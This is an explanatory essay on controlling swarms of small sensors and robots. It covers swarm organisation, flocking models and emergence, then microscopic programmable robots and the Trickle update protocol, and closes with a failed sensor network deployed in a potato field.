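# Controlling swarms of small autonomous sensors and robots

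## Sensor swarms, local rules and group outcomes

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves and that people direct as a group, not one by one. The machines, called nodes, may be robots, drones, software agents or sensors that never move. Each node follows an instruction, called its local rule, and acts only on what it senses or receives from nearby nodes. The group outcome is what the whole swarm then does, whether or not anybody wanted it.

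Roboticists took the idea of swarming from ants, birds and fish. In *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*, Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues (2022) trace swarming in robotics to 1988 and note that research sped up considerably after 2000. Swarms are attractive because nodes can be cheap and simple, users can add more of them for a bigger job, and if one fails another can take its place. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper on military swarms, Verbruggen (2019) gives the example of EuroSWARM, a European project that combined mobile and fixed sensors to watch places such as hostile military camps.

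Experts don't agree on what counts as a swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) use the working definition of several robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal. They found experts who would accept two robots and others who wanted at least 40. A large number of robots is not enough to make a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an outside computer commanded every drone, and they did not coordinate with each other.

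### Four ways to organise a swarm

A central leader collects reports from the other nodes, makes a plan and gives each node its task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where the control centre handles all coordination and the pilots fly the aircraft. In a hierarchy, orders go to several squad leaders, and each passes them on to its own squad.

The other two arrangements have no leader. In consensus coordination, nodes exchange messages until they converge on an answer, by voting or by auction. In an auction, each node might bid its distance from a place that needs inspecting, and the nearest node gets the job. Emergent coordination needs no such exchange. Each node responds to what its neighbours are doing, as fish in a school do, or to changes that other nodes have made in the surroundings, as termites do when building.

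| Structure | Robustness | Bandwidth | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central leader | Weak: losing the leader can cripple the swarm | High: data flow to one node and orders flow back | Highest: planners can work out most behaviour in advance |
| Hierarchy | Better, since squads can ride out some broken links | Lower for the top node, but orders take longer as the swarm grows | Fairly high |
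| Consensus | Good: no single point of failure | Low-bandwidth links between nodes are enough | Lower: people cannot readily follow an agreement while it forms |
| Emergent coordination | Good, and with no messages to jam | Little or none | Lowest: nobody can list specific actions beforehand |

Designers can soften some of these trade-offs. A swarm with a central leader can have a line of succession, so that if the leader is lost, the robot with the lowest tail number takes over, provided it has the equipment to lead. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) suggests that a swarm might also change structure mid-mission and use bandwidth while it is available. Scharre says central planning reaches a good-enough answer sooner, while Verbruggen describes central swarms as slow to distribute commands. Both can be true, because a swarm can make a plan quickly but take longer to deliver it to every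 node.

The table is based more on expert judgement than on measurement, and the judgements aren't independent, because Ekelhof and Persi Paoli take part of their account from an earlier report by Scharre. Many swarm roboticists would also leave out the top row, because they count a centrally led group as an ordinary multi-robot system. The broad pattern is still plausible, because removing the leader removes the group's weakest point but also the only place where someone could have read its plan.

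### A flock that comes apart

In flocking, no plan specifies what the group will do. The physicist Tamás Vicsek and his collaborators modelled flocking with points that move at constant speed, each turning towards the average direction of its neighbours, with some random error. When the points are dense enough or the error is small enough, they all end up travelling together. But the rule doesn't keep them close, so in open space the flock drifts apart.

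Grégoire, Chaté and Tu, in *Moving and staying together without a leader*, added the missing piece. At every time step, each node in their simulation does the following:

1. Turn towards the average heading of the neighbours.
2. Turn away from neighbours that are too close and towards those that are too far off.
3. Add a random error, then take one step forward.

In symbols, the new heading of node $i$ is

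$$\text{the direction of }\big(\alpha A_i + \beta C_i + \eta N_i R_i\big)$$

where $A_i$ is the sum of the neighbours' velocities and $C_i$ is the sum of their pushes and pulls, which balance at a distance of 0.5 units. $R_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in a random direction, scaled by the noise strength $\eta$ and the number of neighbours $N_i$. A node takes account only of its nearest layer of neighbours, and never beyond a distance of 1 unit. The two numbers that matter are the alignment weight $\alpha$ and the cohesion weight $\beta$.

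The group behaves like different states of matter depending on those weights. With weak cohesion, the nodes scatter like a gas. With stronger cohesion, they form a droplet in which they slide past one another, and with much stronger cohesion, they lock into a crystal. Strong alignment sets the droplet or crystal moving. These are examples of emergent behaviour, a group outcome that arises from interactions and is not written into any single node's program.

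Grégoire and colleagues estimated how much cohesion a very large flock in open space needs to stay in one piece. The threshold is about 1.5 at an alignment weight of 1.0. It rises to between 11.7 and 12.7 at a weight of 1.75, depending on which of two estimation methods is used, then falls to 5.6 at a weight of 3.0.

Suppose every node has a cohesion weight of 8. At an alignment value of 1.0, the flock forms a droplet that stays roughly in place. At 3.0, the droplet moves. Someone who wants a slower flock might reasonably try a value in between, such as 1.75, but the flock then disperses, even though the cohesion weight is unchanged and every node still follows its rule.

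*Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, a paper on the same kind of model, describes large groups splitting near the point where they begin to move as one. They form several parts of similar size, joined by thin strands. Small groups with the same settings start moving smoothly and stay whole. Adding nodes can therefore break up a flock even when the rule and both weights stay the same.

### Predicting, designing and checking

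Swarm control involves three separate problems that are easy to confuse. Prediction means working out what the group will do under a known rule. Design means finding a rule that produces a desired group outcome. Checking means determining whether a particular swarm, with its rule already chosen, does what its makers intended.

Even the flock's behaviour is hard to predict. Grégoire and colleagues also tried a simplified calculation that ignores fluctuations in the nodes' velocities. It suggested that collective motion would help hold the flock together, and failed to predict that the flock breaks up near the onset of motion. They had to use simulations instead, but their computers couldn't scan the whole range of both weights in open space, so they simulated a few typical cases. Faster computers would help with the scan, but they wouldn't provide the general method for relating individual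 rules to group behaviour that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say is missing.

Designing a swarm means starting from the desired group behaviour and finding local rules that produce it. Being able to predict what a given set of rules will do doesn't solve this problem, because a designer may have to search through a huge number of possible rules. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, write that people who build simulations tend to play with rules until something interesting appears, and then have great difficulty reproducing it on physical machines. They write that engineers instead choose the behaviour first and write rules to produce it, but the results generally work only in controlled settings. Verbruggen describes a less orderly everyday practice, in which programmers repeatedly make small changes to the algorithm and rerun the experiment until the group does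 what they want.

Design is much more advanced for systems whose intended outcome is itself a protocol, because a protocol can be written down exactly and divided into roles. *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms (Technical Report)* (2026) starts with a written protocol for the whole group and derives from it the local machine that each participant runs. It then proves that the machines will eventually follow the protocol, provided the protocol meets certain conditions. A goal such as "stay together while moving north" is harder to divide into roles.

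Checking a swarm's behavior requires a specification, a precise statement of what the swarm must do and must never do. Engineers sometimes write specifications in a mathematical notation. *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (2025) describes one called Z, which was developed at Oxford and builds specifications from sets and logical statements. A specification for a flock could borrow the measure that Grégoire and colleagues used to locate their threshold, which counts a flock as cohesive if its largest cluster contains at least half the nodes. A program can test this condition. It works for locating a phase transition, but it is probably too weak for a search party because a flock that had lost 49% of its members would still pass.

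Verification means checking that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Validation means gathering evidence that the system does its job in the real setting. Flocking shows why both are needed. In one simulation, 128 nodes flew as a droplet with the cohesion and alignment weights both at 3.0. They were in a small box with wrap-around edges, where a node leaving on the right comes back on the left. For a very large flock in open space, the cohesion threshold at the same alignment weight is 5.6. A tester who used only the box would have approved a setting that fails for a large flock in open space.

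Verbruggen accepts that engineers can verify and validate every individual node, but this does not verify the swarm, because the behaviour in question comes from the interactions between nodes. The number of joint states also grows exponentially as nodes are added (the state explosion problem), so an exhaustive check soon becomes impractical. Mathematical models of the group as a whole avoid some of that work, but they often fail in practice because real nodes act out of step with one another, behave partly at random by design and lack information about the whole swarm. Verbruggen doesn't regard these problems as impossible to solve in principle, and researchers have kept working on them.

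### What counts as emergence

Researchers have long argued about whether emergence is a property of a system or depends on the observer. Many definitions mention surprise or unpredictability, which seems to make it depend on the observer. The complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson has pointed out that emergence then becomes a measure of our ignorance and shrinks once we understand the mechanism. On the opposing view, an emergent phenomenon would occur regardless of what anyone knew, and a result that is not new in kind compared with the parts is not emergent, however surprising it is.

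Vega and Nowzari side with the observer and give a good example. Six evenly spaced objects move steadily round a circle, and an observer must work out what is happening from perfect data on their positions and nothing else.

They may be six points on one rigid wheel, in which case there is only one object and nothing has emerged. They may be six separate things that a current carries round, with no effect on each other. Vega and Nowzari call that nominal emergence, the kind one finds in a clock, where the link between parts and whole is plain. Or each may be a robot with a one-bit sensor that turns one way when it sees another robot ahead and the other way when it doesn't. That is weak emergence: the whole comes from the parts, but through feedback that is hard to follow. Finally, each robot may run a controller that somebody designed to hold a circle around a target. That too is weak emergence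 by their definitions, but they refuse to call it a swarm, because the robots already have the circle in their instructions. (They also discuss strong emergence, in which the whole cannot be reduced to its parts at all. The usual candidate is consciousness, and their analysis of robots leaves it aside.)

The motion is identical in all four cases, so watching it can't show which type of emergence, if any, is present. Vega and Nowzari conclude that the type of emergence depends entirely on the observer's perception and knowledge. That seems stronger than their example supports. Their formal test is whether a node's motion depends on the states of the other nodes, and the answer is the same whoever is watching. Observers reach different verdicts because they know different amounts about the system's inner workings. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*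 (2026) defines emergence by its process, without reference to an observer. The pattern must come from local perception, decentralised interaction and feedback with the environment. Under this definition, group behaviour that a central controller produces is collective but not emergent.

For a swarm operator, the practical difference matters more than the label. The four circles look alike until something disturbs them. Stopping one of the six objects stops a rigid wheel entirely, but if the objects are drifting in a current, the other five continue as before. The robots' response would depend on their rules. An operator who has only watched the circle cannot tell which case applies.

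### Answering for an unwritten mission

Human control is the degree to which people can shape a mission's outcome before and after launch. With a swarm, much of this control is indirect. An operator may switch between stored behaviours, adjust a parameter, steer a few chosen nodes or alter the surroundings, and the nodes' interactions then determine the rest of the outcome.

When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from military aircraft, somebody asked for a flight plan for each drone. There weren't any, because the drones work out their paths in the air. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners had to get used to specifying a box of airspace instead, which controls where the drones may go but not what they do there.

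People will still want someone to answer for what happens inside the box. Verbruggen insists that humans must remain fully accountable for the outcome, but asks whether it is just to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control the system. Stored behaviours make accountability harder to assign because they carry the intentions of designers who may never have pictured the mission. In the case of the flock, one person wrote the rule, another tested it in a box, and a third chose 1.75 because it lay between two values that worked. Each person's actions were defensible, and the program contained no instruction to scatter. Whatever their legal liability, a fair judgement has to begin with what each of them could have known and could still have changed.

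## Smart dust and robots smaller than a grain of salt

Smart dust is a network of tiny wireless sensors, called motes, that people scatter over an area they want to watch. Each mote, or node, takes measurements, processes them a little and sends on the result. Some motes and, more recently, some swimming robots with onboard computers are barely visible to the naked eye. A smaller node has less room for solar cells, memory and an antenna, so people can find out less about it once it is working.

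### From a fly on the wall to a grain of rice

The US military scattered sensors long before the term "smart dust" existed. Dickson (2007), in *Enabling Battlespace Persistent Surveillance*, a paper for the US Air War College, describes Igloo White, a Vietnam War programme in which aircraft and special forces planted about 20,000 sensors to help the Air Force attack traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

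In late 1992, the research institute RAND held a workshop for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, on technologies that might transform warfare within 20 years. Hundley and Gritton (1994) summarise the results in *Future Technology-Driven Revolutions in Military Operations*. One proposal was the "Fly on the Wall", a fly-sized vehicle with sensors, a processor and a radio that would fly, crawl or hop to wherever it was needed. Another was the "Wasp", a similar vehicle with a stinger for disabling enemy equipment.

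The participants' first worry was whether such a small machine could carry enough energy to travel a useful distance. They imagined a vehicle 1 centimetre long with a mass of 1 gram, a third of it battery, which would store about 530 joules. Flying would take 45 milliwatts, so the battery would last 3.3 hours and carry the vehicle about 80 kilometres. Sending 1,000 bits per second over 1 kilometre would take only 25 nanowatts, less than a millionth of the power needed for flight. Hundley and Gritton present these numbers to show that such a vehicle is possible, not as a design.

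The radio estimate doesn't apply to smaller machines. It assumes a 30 gigahertz signal, a larger vehicle nearby with a 10-centimetre dish, and an antenna half a wavelength (5 millimetres) long. That antenna fits on a fly but is about 15 times the length of the microrobots described below. The 25-nanowatt figure also appears to include only the power the antenna radiates, not the power used by the circuits that generate the signal.

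RAND followed the workshop with a study by Brendley and Steeb (1993), *Military application of microelectromechanical systems*, and DARPA held further studies during the 1990s. The Smart Dust project at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the engineer Kristofer Pister, grew out of this work. A mote that stays where it lands spends no energy on movement, the largest item in RAND's energy budget. According to Dickson, the Berkeley project eventually made a mote the size of a grain of rice.

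### Six motes at Twentynine Palms

In 2001, the Berkeley researchers took their motes to Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps training base in the California desert. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Eyes Micro Tracking Sensors* describes the goal as a network of micro-sensors that could track vehicles on the ground. According to Dickson's brief, second-hand account, an uncrewed aircraft dropped six motes, which formed a wireless network, sensed a moving vehicle and sent their data to the aircraft as it circled overhead.

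A single mote can detect a passing vehicle, but estimating the vehicle's speed requires knowing where at least two motes landed and when each one sensed it. If two motes are 50 metres apart and the vehicle reaches the second one 5 seconds after the first, its speed is 10 metres per second. If the motes' clocks differ by one second, the estimate could be as low as 8.3 or as high as 12.5 metres per second. To track a vehicle, the motes therefore need synchronized clocks as well as a way to pass messages.

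The aircraft was as important as the motes because small, low-powered radios have a short range. A network on the ground needs something nearby to collect its data, and its operators get no new data while the collector is away.

The test showed that the drop, network, sensing and data recovery could work together outdoors. Six motes and one vehicle were too few to show how often a larger network would miss a vehicle or lose a message.

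### A robot with 512 bits of memory

The motes at Twentynine Palms couldn't move. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot closer to RAND's fly, although it swims and is far smaller. The team, from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan, fitted solar cells, temperature sensors, a light receiver, a processor, memory and four electrodes onto a chip measuring 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). They estimate that its volume is one ten-thousandth that of the smallest previous digitally programmable robot.

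The robot runs on about 100 nanowatts. Propulsion takes about 60 nanowatts, so movement still uses the most power, as the RAND participants expected. Penn Engineering's press release, *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025), gives 75 nanowatts as the output of the solar cells, while the University of Michigan's, *World’s smallest programmable robots perform tasks*, gives the same figure as the power for running the program.

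The shortage of power also limits memory. Dense modern memory leaks too much current, so the designers used an older manufacturing process with bigger transistors that leak less. The robot has room for 32 instructions of 11 bits each, 16 bytes of data and four one-byte registers for calculations. The total is 512 bits, or about 64 characters of plain text.

To make a useful program fit, the designers packed a lot into each instruction. One command takes a temperature reading and stores it, and another repeats a chosen movement a set number of times. The operator sends the program by light:

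1. One LED shines on the dish and powers the robots.
2. A second LED flashes a passcode.
3. A robot that recognises the passcode treats the flashes that follow as bits and writes them to its memory.
4. The robot runs the program, either in step with the flashing LED or on its own clock.

The robot's path depends only on which electrodes are positive. The electrodes drive a current through the surrounding liquid, moving ions that drag the liquid along, and the flow carries the robot. Of the 16 possible settings, 14 make the robot move in a straight line, follow an arc or turn on the spot. It typically travels at 3 to 5 micrometres per second, so it takes more than a minute to cover its own length. A full turn typically takes between 20 minutes and an hour.

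Lassiter and colleagues gave the robot a simple local rule for finding warmth. It swims in an arc if its latest temperature reading is lower than the previous one, and turns on the spot if the reading is higher. When there was no temperature difference across the dish, the robot turned in place. When they cooled the area around it, it swam in an arc until it reached a warmer region, then went back to turning. When they reversed the gradient, it swam in the opposite direction. Nobody steered the robot during this test, which is good evidence that the loop from sensor to program to movement works on board.

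In a second test, the robot had to report the temperature. It has no radio, so it sends a reading by wiggling. The program switches the polarity of the front-right electrodes in a pattern called Manchester encoding, in which a change in one direction stands for a 1 and a change in the other for a 0. The researchers film the movement through a microscope and decode the number. The team put robots in a cold bath and let it warm to room temperature, and the robots' readings agreed with those from a thermometer probe in the bath. The paper gives a resolution of 0.2 °C, and the press releases put the accuracy at about a third of a degree.

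### Who coordinates the robots

The robots don't respond to their neighbours as fish do, although the press releases describe them as travelling in coordinated groups, like a school of fish. Lassiter and colleagues write that the robots do not communicate directly with each other. The researchers tested robots one at a time unless they were deliberately reprogramming a group. The group demonstration used two robots in the same dish, and each followed its own sequence of movements and ignored instructions meant for the other.

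In the paper, each robot recognises two passcodes, one shared by all robots and one shared by robots of its type. The two robots in the demonstration could receive separate instructions because they were of different types. If a dish held ten robots of one type, a message to that type would reprogram all ten. The addressing is therefore less precise than Penn Engineering's description suggests, which says each robot has a unique address.

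The coordinated groups come from a companion study, *Electrokinetic Propulsion for Electronically Integrated Microscopic Robots* (Hanson, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2024), which used different robots whose only electronics were solar cells and electrodes. A camera tracked the robots, an outside computer worked out where each should go, and a device that shapes light into patterns varied the amount reaching each robot's left and right engines. In one test, the computer assigned each point in a list of targets to the nearest robot, and the group rearranged itself into lines and triangles. In another, it gave each follower the current position of another robot as its target, which produced a chain behind a leader.

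| | Lassiter and colleagues | Hanson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | On the robot | Outside the dish |
| Steering | The robot's circuits switch its electrodes | Patterned light powers the left or right engine |
| Speed | 3 to 5 micrometres per second | Up to one body length per second |
| Group motion | Two robots on separate paths | Lines, triangles, parallel paths and a chain |
| Messages between robots | None | None |

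Neither study produced a fast, self-organising group of tiny computers, but Penn Engineering's release could easily give that impression because it covers both studies and calls all the machines "the robots". Hanson and colleagues call their groups swarms, but an outside computer directed every robot, as in Intel's drone show.

Robots this small normally rely on outside equipment. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* describes onboard sensing and steering as currently difficult for microscopic robots, and suggests using external units for both as an intermediate step. Larger robots can already coordinate by messaging their neighbours.

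Lassiter and colleagues suggest that a central controller could imitate such messages. A camera would read one robot's wiggle, and the computer would flash the content to another robot. This would be slow, but the computer could keep a copy of every message. If later robots communicate directly, their operators will lose that complete record unless they find a way to listen in.

### What an operator can find out

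Suppose a robot searching for the warmest part of a dish settles in the wrong place. The camera recording shows its path, and the operator's computer may have kept the program that the lamp sent, but neither includes the temperature readings behind the robot's choice. The robot's rule compares only the two latest readings, so it doesn't need to keep older ones. Even a log that used all 16 bytes of data memory, at one byte per reading, would hold only 16 readings.

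The times in the log would also be unreliable, because the onboard clock speeds up with heat. A start-up routine that takes 60 seconds at 10 °C takes only 20 seconds at 40 °C. If a robot moved between warm and cool water, it would be hard to tell from its log when anything happened.

Getting a log out would be slow as well. The robot uses the same electrodes to travel and to report, and the rest of its program waits while it wiggles to send data. Because it moves only a few micrometres per second, each bit has to last long enough for a camera to see the movement. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that a more advanced manufacturing process could increase the memory nearly a hundredfold, to roughly 6,000 bytes by the count above. That would be enough for thousands of readings, but it wouldn't speed up reporting.

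The robot's instruction set has no command for reading back its program, so an operator has to judge from its behaviour whether a new program arrived. Some of the team's reprogramming attempts failed when the light levels were wrong. A designer could have each program make the robot signal a version number by wiggling, which would take up about three of the program's 32 instructions.

The operator can stop every robot at once by switching off the lamp in a dark room, because light is their only source of power. This probably also erases their memory, since the robots have no battery and go back to their default routine when the power returns. Anyone investigating a failure would do better to collect the robots' reports before turning off the light.

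The shared passcode lets an operator reprogram every robot in the dish with one message, but it was designed to stop random flickers of light from altering a program and offers little protection against a person. Anyone who knew the passcode and had a suitable LED could also reprogram the robots, which would keep no record of who sent the message. This hardly matters for now, because the robots are in a laboratory dish and the people responsible for them are in the room, but it would matter a great deal if the robots were used outside a laboratory.

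### Surveillance dust and other promises

The proposed medical uses are further off than the press releases might suggest. Penn Engineering says the robots could monitor the health of individual cells, using temperature as a sign of cell activity. In the tests, though, the robots measured the temperature of a liquid bath, usually very dilute hydrogen peroxide. Hanson and colleagues found that the same kind of propulsion slows as the liquid becomes more conductive, which is a problem in salty body fluids. Lassiter and colleagues sensibly propose keeping the robots in their own liquid above the tissue and letting heat pass between the two.

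The penny-per-robot price is also a projection. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that the robots in the batch they bought cost under a dollar each, and expect the cost to fall to a penny if a manufacturer produces them at scale.

Military forecasts went much further. Dickson wrote in 2007 that smart dust could meet the US military's need for constant surveillance by 2025. He used the name for both the rice-sized Berkeley mote and "networked molecular particles" that would settle over a battlefield and report on the enemy's movements, habits and even intentions. He acknowledged that wind could carry the particles away, an ant hill could block their signals and an enemy could jam them. He called for research into much smaller power supplies.

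These obstacles matter only if a particle can send a signal, and the microrobots show how hard that is. They appeared in the year Dickson had chosen, and at 340,000 nanometres long they are enormous compared with a molecule. They have no radio, measure only temperature and can't move without liquid around them. The Berkeley motes could report to an aircraft, but they were visible and had room for a radio. Neither device is close to an invisible cloud that watches people from the air, and a device as small as the microrobots with the range of the motes would need a new way to send messages.

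## A sensor network in a potato field

When sensors can message their neighbours, an operator can reprogram all of them by reaching only one. That sensor passes the new program to its neighbours, and they pass it on in turn. Trickle is a local rule for doing this efficiently, and its effect on the group is unusually easy to predict. In 2005, a Dutch team ran a protocol that uses Trickle, together with several other sensible rules, on sensors in a potato field and received about 2% of the messages that the sensors should have sent.

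### How Trickle spreads an update

Levis, Patel and colleagues designed the rule in *Trickle* (2004) for motes that nobody would visit for months, such as sensors in bird burrows or on zebra collars. The batteries have to last that long, and radio messages use a lot of their energy. Sending a 64-kilobyte program uses about as much energy as sending a 40-byte summary of its version once a minute for a day. Updates are rare, so motes that send these summaries too often soon use more energy on them than on programs.

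Levis, Clausen and colleagues (2011), in *The Trickle Algorithm*, turned the rule into an internet standard. Each node does the following:

1. Start an interval whose length lies between a set minimum and a set maximum.
2. Set a counter, $c$, to zero and pick a random sending time in the second half of the interval.
3. Add one to $c$ whenever a message arrives that is consistent with the node's own data, such as the same version number.
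4. At the sending time, send a summary if $c$ is below a threshold, $k$. Otherwise, stay silent.
5. When the interval ends, double its length, up to the maximum, and go back to step 2.
6. If an inconsistent message arrives, cut the interval to the minimum and go back to step 2. (If the interval is already at the minimum, carry on.)

The threshold is usually between 1 and 5. Suppose it is 1, and nodes A, B, C and D are within radio range of each other and all have version 5 of a program. They begin a 60-second interval together, and each picks a time between 30 and 60 seconds.

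| Node | Sending time | Counter at that time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 34 seconds | 0 | Announces version 5 |
| A | 41 seconds | 1 | Stays silent |
| D | 47 seconds | 1 | Stays silent |
| C | 52 seconds | 1 | Stays silent |

One message is enough to confirm that all four agree. The next interval lasts 120 seconds, the one after that 240, and so on up to the maximum.

Now an operator loads version 6 onto D. D cuts its interval to the minimum, say 1 second, and announces version 6 in the second half of it. This conflicts with the version on A, B and C, so they cut their intervals to 1 second too. If A's sending time comes first, A announces version 5, while B and C stay silent because A's message matches their own data. D receives the old version number and broadcasts the new program, which all three can receive from the same transmission. They install it, announce version 6 at short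 intervals for nodes further away, and gradually lengthen their intervals again.

Levis and colleagues calculate that, with intervals ranging from 1 second to an hour, an update requires about eleven extra messages, but the network reacts roughly 3,000 times faster than it would at hourly intervals. In their simulations of 400 motes, a new program reached the last mote in 16 seconds when the motes were close together and in about 70 seconds when they were far apart. In an office with 19 real motes, it took 22 seconds on average and just over a minute at worst.

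### Traffic in a crowded network

Adding nodes hardly increases the traffic. If 400 nodes had been in range of B and had all received its message, that one message would still have been enough. Nodes that are all in range of each other send a total of $k$ messages per interval, however many nodes there are, if no messages are lost and all the intervals start together.

Lost messages increase the number of messages sent, but only slowly. If each node has a 10% chance of missing each message, about ten out of 100 nodes miss B's announcement. One of those ten then sends its own, which about one of the others misses. That node sends a third message, which is usually the last. A network of 1,000 nodes needs about one more message. Traffic grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes in range, and Levis and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable if even the node that misses the most messages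 is to stay up to date.

The other condition, that intervals start together, rarely holds for long without extra messages to synchronise the clocks. In the first version of Trickle, a node could send at any point in its interval. A node whose interval began just after B's message could send almost immediately, before it had received anything in that interval. These needless messages make traffic grow with the square root of the number of nodes, so a hundred times as many nodes would send about ten times as many messages.

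That is why nodes listen for the first half of each interval. After B sends, any node partway through an interval has counted B's message and stays silent, and any node starting a new interval must wait half of it before sending. When $k$ is 1, messages are therefore at least half an interval apart, so at most two are sent per interval. In general, the limit is $2k$ messages per interval, and when messages are lost it again grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

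Researchers had no prediction this exact for the flock and had to find out its behaviour by simulation. But Trickle's prediction has limits too. When Levis and colleagues simulated more than 128 motes in a square 50 feet across, with one-second intervals, traffic rose sharply. Motes that were out of range of each other sent at the same moment, and their messages collided at the motes in between. A mote that misses messages sends more of its own, which causes more collisions. Levis and colleagues treat this as an extreme case, because intervals in a settled network are more likely to last tens of minutes. The prediction still depends on how busy the radio channel is, though, and other traffic usually shares the channel with Trickle.

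Nodes also need the same settings. Levis and colleagues warn in the 2011 standard that a single node with a threshold of 2, among neighbours with a threshold of 1, can end up sending in every interval and draining its battery. If nodes disagree about what counts as consistent, the network may never settle. Trickle compares only version numbers, so a faulty or obsolete program spreads as quickly as a good one if its number is the highest.

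### A hundred sensors and a fungus

*Murphy Loves Potatoes* (2006), by Langendoen, Baggio and Visser, describes a pilot project to protect potatoes from phytophthora, a fungal disease that can destroy the harvest of a large region. The disease depends heavily on humidity and temperature among the leaves, which a distant weather station can't measure. A farmer could use sensors in the crop to decide when to spray and which parts of the field need it. The computer scientists, from Delft University of Technology, also wanted to see how protocols they had developed in simulation would perform outdoors.

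The project had a budget of €300,000 and planned to use 150 nodes for three months. It used 109, which cost about €250 each and stood on poles 75 centimetres high. Each node took a reading every minute and sent a batch of ten readings every ten minutes to a gateway at the edge of the field, directly or through other nodes. The farmer needed advice once a day, in the morning, so the data could arrive hours late and still be useful.

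Each node ran several protocols. T-MAC, which the Delft group had written, switched the radio and processor off when there was nothing to send or receive. MintRoute chose the neighbour that would forward a node's messages towards the gateway. The team expected to need bug fixes during the season, so they added Deluge, which copies new programs across a network by radio. Deluge uses Trickle to control its announcements, according to course slides by Repantis (2005) in *The Dynamic Behavior of a Data Dissemination Protocol for Network Programming*. The 2011 standard cites the original Deluge paper as an example of Trickle in use.

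The team placed the nodes on 1 June 2005 in front of four camera crews. One by one, the nodes began to report, but many messages went missing, partly because Deluge was flooding the network with an unnecessary update. The team had probably failed to erase an old program from some nodes' storage. As nesCT's *Example Application* explains, all nodes running Deluge keep trying to spread a program so that those with patchy connections eventually get it. They do the same with an old program left in storage. Trickle limits the number of announcements, but sending the program itself still takes many messages, and T-MAC collapses under heavy traffic.

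On the evening of 5 June, as thunderstorms crossed the Netherlands, the whole network stopped sending data. A visit a few days later showed that the nodes had run out of battery. The large batteries had not arrived in time, and the small substitutes had lasted four days, about as long as expected if the radio and processor never slept. Langendoen and colleagues conclude that the Deluge updates had apparently kept every node awake, and that unnecessarily long routes had added to the drain.

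Deluge may not have been the only cause of the power drain. T-MAC's power-saving mode had given so much trouble that the team removed it for a trial in May, and they don't report when they put it back. The nodes also used far too much power later in the season, after the team had reinstalled the software on all of them. If the nodes had the 7,200 milliamp-hour batteries specified in the design by then, and lasted three weeks, they were using power at about 60% of the June rate. The radio was supposed to be on 11% of the time. Langendoen and colleagues suspected that nodes were wasting energy on their neighbours' traffic, but nodes with 5 neighbours lasted only a third longer than nodes with 70, so something else must have been draining them as well.

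### Seventy neighbours and sixteen places

The long routes came from reasonable rules that conflicted. On each node, MintRoute kept a list of up to 16 neighbours, scored them on how reliably their messages arrived, and picked the best one to forward the node's messages. When the list was full and a new neighbour appeared, MintRoute dropped the one with the lowest score. In the field, about 70 nodes were in direct range of the gateway, but most of them had dropped it from their lists. Those nodes sent their messages through other nodes when they could have reached the gateway in one step.

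T-MAC kept its own list of 20 neighbours and never replaced any of them. If MintRoute picked a neighbour that wasn't on T-MAC's list, T-MAC discarded the message. The team had also transported the nodes to the field together, so the lists filled up on the way, and some of the listed nodes were out of range once they were on their poles.

Every node was following its rules. A short list of neighbours is sensible on a device with 4 kilobytes of working memory, and dropping the weakest one seems reasonable. Someone inspecting a single node would have found it awake, in contact with neighbours and sending data on schedule. The fault was in the combination of lists, which left messages without a usable route.

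The team removed T-MAC's list and made every node that received a message directly from the gateway use the gateway as its next step. On 22 June, six people spent a whole day replacing the batteries and software. Healthy nodes then began to restart every two to six hours, for reasons the team hadn't found when they wrote their account. MintRoute made this minor problem serious. A restarted node's message numbers went back to zero, so MintRoute quickly removed the node from its neighbours' lists. It would not readmit the node until it had been active for a while, but the node couldn't become more active without a route.

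The gateway also had a power problem. The Wageningen partners had chosen its solar panel and battery assuming that its Wi-Fi would switch on once every ten minutes, but the Delft team's software kept the Wi-Fi on permanently. After some weeks, the gateway began to lose power soon after midnight and come back a few hours after sunrise. It therefore missed the readings at dawn, when humidity peaks and the data matter most for predicting disease.

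Most nodes ran out of battery in mid-July, and the last message arrived on 8 August. The gateway had received 5,874 messages, about 2% of the 293,000 or so that 97 nodes should produce if each sends one every ten minutes for three weeks. The team hoped to recover the rest from the nodes' own logs, but after the harvest they discovered that a programming error had made every write to the logs fail without warning.

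### Which faults a single node could have shown

The following is a rough judgement, based on the team's account, of the smallest test that could have exposed each fault.

| Fault | Smallest useful test |
|---|---|
| Four of the first five nodes couldn't read their sensors, because of a mirrored connector | One node with its real cable |
| Nodes failed to save their logs | One node running the complete program |
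| The gateway lost power before dawn | The gateway alone, left running until its battery drained |
| An old program spread through the network | Two nodes, one with the old program in storage |
| Restarted nodes lost their routes | A few nodes, one of which restarts |
| The gateway dropped off MintRoute's lists | More than 16 nodes in range of each other |
| T-MAC discarded messages to unlisted neighbours | More than 20 nodes in range of each other |
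| Healthy nodes restarted | Unclear, since nobody had found the cause |

Much of the damage came from faults that could occur without a network. Testing one assembled node could have revealed the logging fault, which alone left the project without its fallback. The team had tested the logging code by itself, and it had worked, but they needed to test a complete node and read back what it had stored.

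The neighbour lists are different, because the team came close to catching that problem in testing. Before the deployment they ran about ten nodes for several days, and made them send data ten times as often to imitate a network of 100. The test passed. It reproduced the traffic of a large network, but each node had only about ten possible neighbours, so a list with 16 places could never overflow. As Langendoen and colleagues put it, 10 × 10 is not 100. They might not have needed 100 nodes, though. For the following year they began building a laboratory network of at least 25, which would overfill both lists if every node were in range. A tester who knew the sizes of the lists could have worked this out in advance, but it takes a close reading of both protocols to notice that they keep separate lists.

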